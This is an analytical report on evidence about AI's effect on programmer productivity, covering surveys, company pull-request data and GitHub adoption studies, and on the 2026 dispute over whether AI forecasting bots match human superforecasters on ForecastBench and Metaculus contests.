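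In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) separates three quantities that people tend to confuse. Suppose a programmer spends four hours a day on coding, which AI makes four times as fast, and four hours on other work, which AI doesn't affect. The programmer keeps the same schedule after getting AI and so produces four times as much code.

| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do the old day's work | 8 hours / (1 + 4) hours | 1.6 times |
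| Value of the day's work | √(4 × 1) | 2 times |
| Time to do the new day's work | (16 + 4) hours / 8 hours | 2.5 times |

The middle row uses a formula from METR's note, in which value is the square root of the product of the two kinds of output. The programmer could truthfully report a gain of 4, 2.5, 2 or 1.6, depending on which question was asked.

When asked how much value AI adds to their work, people seem to answer with how much faster it makes them. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value between February and April 2026. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The survey probably overrepresents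 some groups, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains.

### Twice as many code changes at one company

Output can be counted rather than estimated. He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

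Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's share of the increase, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose about 12% on adoption and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so it could come from AI or from something else. If the comparison is sound, AI therefore multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

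The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Reversals of earlier changes increased per developer, but more slowly than the number of changes, so their share of all changes did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though counting reversals would not detect code that works today but is hard to maintain later.

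The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the changes. The increase in output therefore depended partly on people checking less of the code.

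### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra code further. For a sample of more than 100,000 developers, they combined public records from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately.

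The gains in commits, which are saved bundles of code changes, grew with each generation of tools. They were 40% with autocomplete, 140% after adding agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% after adding agents that work alone. But the gains shrink at each step towards a finished product:

| Output per developer | With all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
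| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

These figures average each developer's percentage change, so they don't show how much more the whole group produced. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. The bottom row covers fewer people, because most developers had published no release in the weeks before adoption. A count of releases also ignores their size, so a team that kept publishing monthly but put twice as many features in each release would show no gain.

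Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A and people's effort stays the same, the next stage grows by this factor:

growth = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

- θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output.
- σ is how easily more of that output can replace human effort.

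They estimate σ at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. The table assumes θ = 0.5 for illustration and adds the case σ = 1, where substitution is easier:

| Increase in code | Growth at the next stage, σ = 0.25 | Growth at the next stage, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.14 times | 1.18 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.24 times | 1.67 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 3.16 times |
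| Unlimited | 1.26 times | Unlimited |

With σ at 0.25, improving the code-writing model soon stops raising output at the next stage. Further gains then require people to spend more time on review and other later work, or AI to take over part of that work.

Anthropic reports that its engineers each merge eight times as much code as before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic models this means researchers' output has more than doubled, if each line is as useful and concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The GitHub data give a reason to doubt that the extra lines are as useful and concise, since 17.3 times as many lines of code came with only 2.8 times as many commits, or about six times as many lines per commit.

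Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

### How the findings fit together

| Study | Period of the work | What it measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer |
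| METR's second trial | From August 2025 | Time per task | 4% or 18% shorter |
| METR's transcripts | January 2026 | Time on tasks given to AI | 1.5 to 13 times as fast, at most |
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | Pull requests per developer | 1.5 to 2.09 times as many |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2022 to March 2026 | Software releases per developer | 1.3 times as many |

The slowdown was measured with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, while the later studies include much stronger agents. The kind of project also matters. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial used only mature projects. It also covered only a few months, so it would have missed most of a gain that grows with practice.

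A programmer can also take longer over each task and still finish more of them. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and three with an agent, but the programmer can run three agents at once. The programmer then averages eight tasks per eight-hour day instead of four. A trial that timed single tasks would record a 50% slowdown.

The two studies of output hardly conflict, because they counted different things. On pull requests, which both counted, Demirer and colleagues found an even larger increase than the company had. The 30% refers to a much later stage, after people have decided what to build, checked it and prepared it for users. A programmer can accurately report writing a feature in an hour instead of a day even if customers wait almost as long for it as before.

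### What a programmer's report is good for

A report that a model built a working program is good evidence that it can, especially if others can inspect the program, but one success does not show how often the model fails on similar work. Programmers are also well placed to notice when a new model can do something the last one couldn't, as the participant in METR's trial did. Programmers who turn down paid work because it forbids AI show that they value the tools, although they may value the reduced effort as much as the speed.

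A claimed multiple such as "five times faster" is much weaker evidence. The 2025 trial shows that programmers can report a speedup when AI slowed them down, and the transcripts show that even a correct figure for AI-assisted tasks can greatly exceed the gain in a person's total output. A claimed multiple is more useful if the programmer describes the task and says whether they would have done it without AI.

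Measurements of speed also go out of date quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of one hour, and the longest that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is 27 hours. With the slope that METR's data give for GPT-5, a model with a one-hour horizon should complete about 36% of two-hour tasks, and one with a 27-hour horizon about 90%. The 27-hour horizon was measured on different tasks, so the gain on tasks like those in the 2025 trial is uncertain, but the trial's 19% slowdown is almost no evidence of how current models affect programmers' speed.

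METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that avoided asking people to give up AI. Participants all had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The task had a clear numerical goal, which suits current models, so the gain on ordinary work may be smaller. But if four months of progress can make that much difference, a careful study of task speed can be out of date before it comes out.

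Findings about whole organisations may hold for longer. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three major model releases, but they could have missed one because so few developers still worked without AI. Reviewing and releasing software will probably remain bottlenecks until companies trust models with those steps too.

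## The dispute over whether AI matches the best human forecasters

AI programs now enter forecasting contests, and since July 2026 observers have disagreed about whether the best programs are as accurate as the best people. If they are, AI could make many of the forecasts that institutions now buy from panels. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports getting a forecast from one of these programs in five minutes for $8. He expects that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

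### Two tests on events that have not happened yet

Most early claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters came from backtests, in which a program predicts events that are already over. Its training text or a web search can then reveal the outcome. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of work by the forecasting website Metaculus and others, treats such results as suspect for this reason. The two main tests avoid this problem because they use only questions about future events.

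The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due. The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. AI systems have been answering new questions ever since, so the institute has to correct for differences in question difficulty.

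On market questions, the correction compares each forecaster's Brier score with the market's own, as Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

index = (1 − √(adjusted score + C)) × 100

C is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. In August 2026 C was 0.0769, which made their index 75.6. On questions of average difficulty, always answering 50% would give an index of 50, and perfect foresight would give 100.

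Metaculus puts both sides on the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 season of its FutureEval contest, 173 programs, or bots, answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten of the site's Pro Forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so a bot could not join the team by being lucky on the shared ones. Each team's forecast is the median or average of its members' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the score is:

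head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are those the teams gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the Pros gave it 70%, the bots score −15.

### From a clear human lead to a near tie

When Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced ForecastBench, superforecasters clearly beat the best model. They still led in October 2025, when *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. Extending the trend gave a parity date of November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

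The institute's expert panel, LEAP, expected a longer wait. In Wave 5, published on 23 February 2026, the median forecast was that AI would beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028 among superforecasters, by 2030 among experts and by 2033 among the public.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that many of the superforecasters had given an early date because they thought the test favoured AI. They cited the old human scores, the many questions that depend on data, and the number of AI attempts, and the full report included these reasons. One respondent wrote that some system would eventually pass the mark by chance. The objection is a fair criticism of the word "bullish", since a forecaster can expect AI to win a test without thinking it the better forecaster. But the summary said that the significance of the achievement was debated, and the objection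 does not change the three dates.

In April, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. A system from Cassi AI overtook them on those questions at the end of June. On 16 July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which called systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

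The Metaculus contests show an even sharper change. Negative scores mean that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

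The summer score comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026. The interval beside it is calculated from his reported p-value of 0.935. If every question were yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean the Pros typically gave the actual outcome 22% more probability than the bots did (55% instead of 45%, for example). At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%.

Individual Pros did better against the bots than one would expect from the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, and in summer Pros still took the top four places. This is partly because Metaculus ranks individuals by total score, which penalises a bot for every question it misses. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions, but its average score was the fifth highest overall. Combining forecasts helped the bots. In spring, the best single bot scored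 −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots reversed the benefit, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in summer.

### What "ahead", "indistinguishable" and "parity" claim

The Pros had the higher average on the summer 2026 questions, but they might not win on a new set. The p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of such contests. It is not the probability that the teams are equally good.

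"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that a test failed to rule out equality, which is more likely when there is less data. In late 2024 the bots trailed the Pros by 8.9 points, but the interval just included zero, so the two were already statistically indistinguishable, though nobody would have called that parity. The summer 2026 score is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise. It is compatible with anything from the Pros being better by 6.6 points to the bots being better by 6.1.

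Parity is a stronger claim, that any difference is too small to matter. To support it, a tester has to choose the largest gap that would count as negligible and show that the plausible range lies inside it. The usual test uses a 90% interval, which for these two seasons is roughly −4.3 to 1.8 and −5.6 to 5.0:

| Largest negligible gap | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Parity not shown | Parity not shown |
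| 5 points | Parity shown | Parity not shown |
| 10 points | Parity shown | Parity shown |

A ten-point gap is like giving 63% to an outcome the Pros gave 70%, a difference few clients would call negligible. So the contests show that the bots are close to the Pros and have made up most of the 20-point deficit, but not that the two teams are equal. If the Pros' true lead were 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions, eight times as many as in spring, for a measured lead of that size to be statistically significant.

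The July announcement has the same weakness. The institute reports a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. None of these is low enough to reject equality, but 0.14 is some evidence of a real shortfall. The institute said the results fit parity better than outperformance, and its accompanying table still ranked the superforecasters first overall. "Likely reached parity" is a reasonable guess for Cassi's system but generous for the others.

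### Old human scores and visible market prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published within days as a reply, argues that the Forecasting Research Institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with a one-time measurement of people who worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. ForecastBench averaged about eight superforecasters per question, while Good Judgment normally uses at least 16 and lets them discuss and revise. These differences handicap the humans. A commenter on the institute's October post argued that the comparison is also unfair to the AI, because the human score is the median of a group and the AI score may come from a single model.

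The age of the human scores matters less now that Metaculus, which collects new human forecasts every season, also finds a close result. Good Judgment's reply cited Metaculus as reporting that Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". That was already out of date because the spring questions had closed in April, but Metaculus did not publish its analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), until 2 September.

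Another of the company's objections is that AI systems may simply copy market prices. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated what pure copying would earn on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecast | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown, copied exactly | 70.9 |
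| The market's price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Copying market prices may explain many of the scores, but not Cassi's, which is higher than even the newer price would have earned. Of the 527 entries with enough results, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some referred to them in their reasoning.

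The table is not enough to determine whether Cassi's system is better than the superforecasters. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions, and by the intervals Dominus gives, the uncertainty in the gap between the two is larger than either's lead over the market. Half of the market questions also had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for skill. The human index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because C had risen, although the superforecasters' forecasts had not changed. The rise in C affects everyone's index, so it cannot have caused the change in order, but it makes comparing an April score with an August one misleading.

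Good Judgment's best evidence that humans forecast better concerns US interest rates. By its account, the Financial Times found that an AI system predicted Federal Reserve decisions about as well as the market did, and relied heavily on market prices. Before the cut of September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market in the low 90s, and the AI below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but an event that one side puts at 92% and the other at 100% is little evidence of which forecasts better, and a single central bank makes few decisions on which to compare them.

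### Specialized systems and ordinary chatbots

The near tie involves programs built for forecasting. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. Several such programs use the same GPT or Claude models that anyone can use, but with much more elaborate software around them.

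Metaculus measures the models' own contribution with simpler bots, which get one fixed prompt and a summary of the news. Spring 2026 was the first season in which none of these bots reached the top ten. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolds added 5 to 11 points per question in autumn 2025. The models themselves were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a scaffold was worth roughly nine months of progress. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put the lag at about six months and expected ordinary models to match top humans by the end of the year. In May, the Metaculus review projected that single-prompt bots would do so in June 2027. The results for the best bots therefore may not apply to a chatbot that someone asks for a probability today.

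### What changed one forecaster's mind

In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were close. He had doubted that models could produce new insights, but their solutions to open mathematical problems convinced him that they could. He also came to think that judgment matters less than he had believed. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, but a program can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, a program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

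De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest, and Good Judgment has one on the other side. He is still careful about the evidence. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions, but he compared such results to exhibition matches. He also says that programs still fail to read some web pages, make mistakes with probability and are sometimes overconfident.

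Alexander goes further. In July he thought the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart, though bots were perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. By November he wrote that AI equals or beats top humans on "traditional forecasting questions". The Metaculus results support the claim that AI is about as good as top humans on short-term questions, but they don't show that it is better.

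He limits the claim to traditional questions because others are harder to answer or score. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Specialists told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters, and a new test is under way.

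Causal questions are even harder. A developer may double a model's training budget because early tests went well, so the model could score highly without the bigger budget being the cause. A forecast of the score given a doubled budget would then be correct but still mislead someone deciding whether to spend the money. Nobody can rerun history to check a causal forecast, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

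The deeper disagreement is about whether AI will pull ahead after tying with the best human forecasters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. A tie fits their prediction, but a steadily improving system would also tie with people on its way past human level. Alexander thinks the next year or two of contests should show which view is right.

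### AI forecasts of AI progress

A program that forecasts elections and interest rates well may still be poor at predicting the capabilities of the next reasoning model. Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval reports a separate score for questions about AI progress. FutureEval includes questions about AI, but Metaculus breaks down its spring results by question type rather than subject.

The existing evidence is discouraging. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.90. This is a single question, and Alexander notes that some experts don't accept that AI is an exception to normal forecasting skill. But people have made similarly low forecasts about AI for years.

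Some bots may share that bias by design. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible advice for most political questions, but it could make a bot's benchmark forecasts badly wrong, because scores can jump from one model to the next. The specialized systems use their own instructions, so the problem may not affect them.

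The trend line did well at predicting the date of parity, which was itself a question about AI progress. It pointed to November 2026, while the median superforecaster in LEAP's survey said 2028. The institute announced probable parity in July 2026. However, the panel was forecasting when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, which is harder than matching it, so its answer may still turn out to be right.

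No AI forecaster has yet been shown to predict the next model's scores better than a trend line. Testers could check this directly with little work by recording forecasts from an AI program, a superforecaster and a trend line before each release, all for the same benchmark, scaffold and effort setting.
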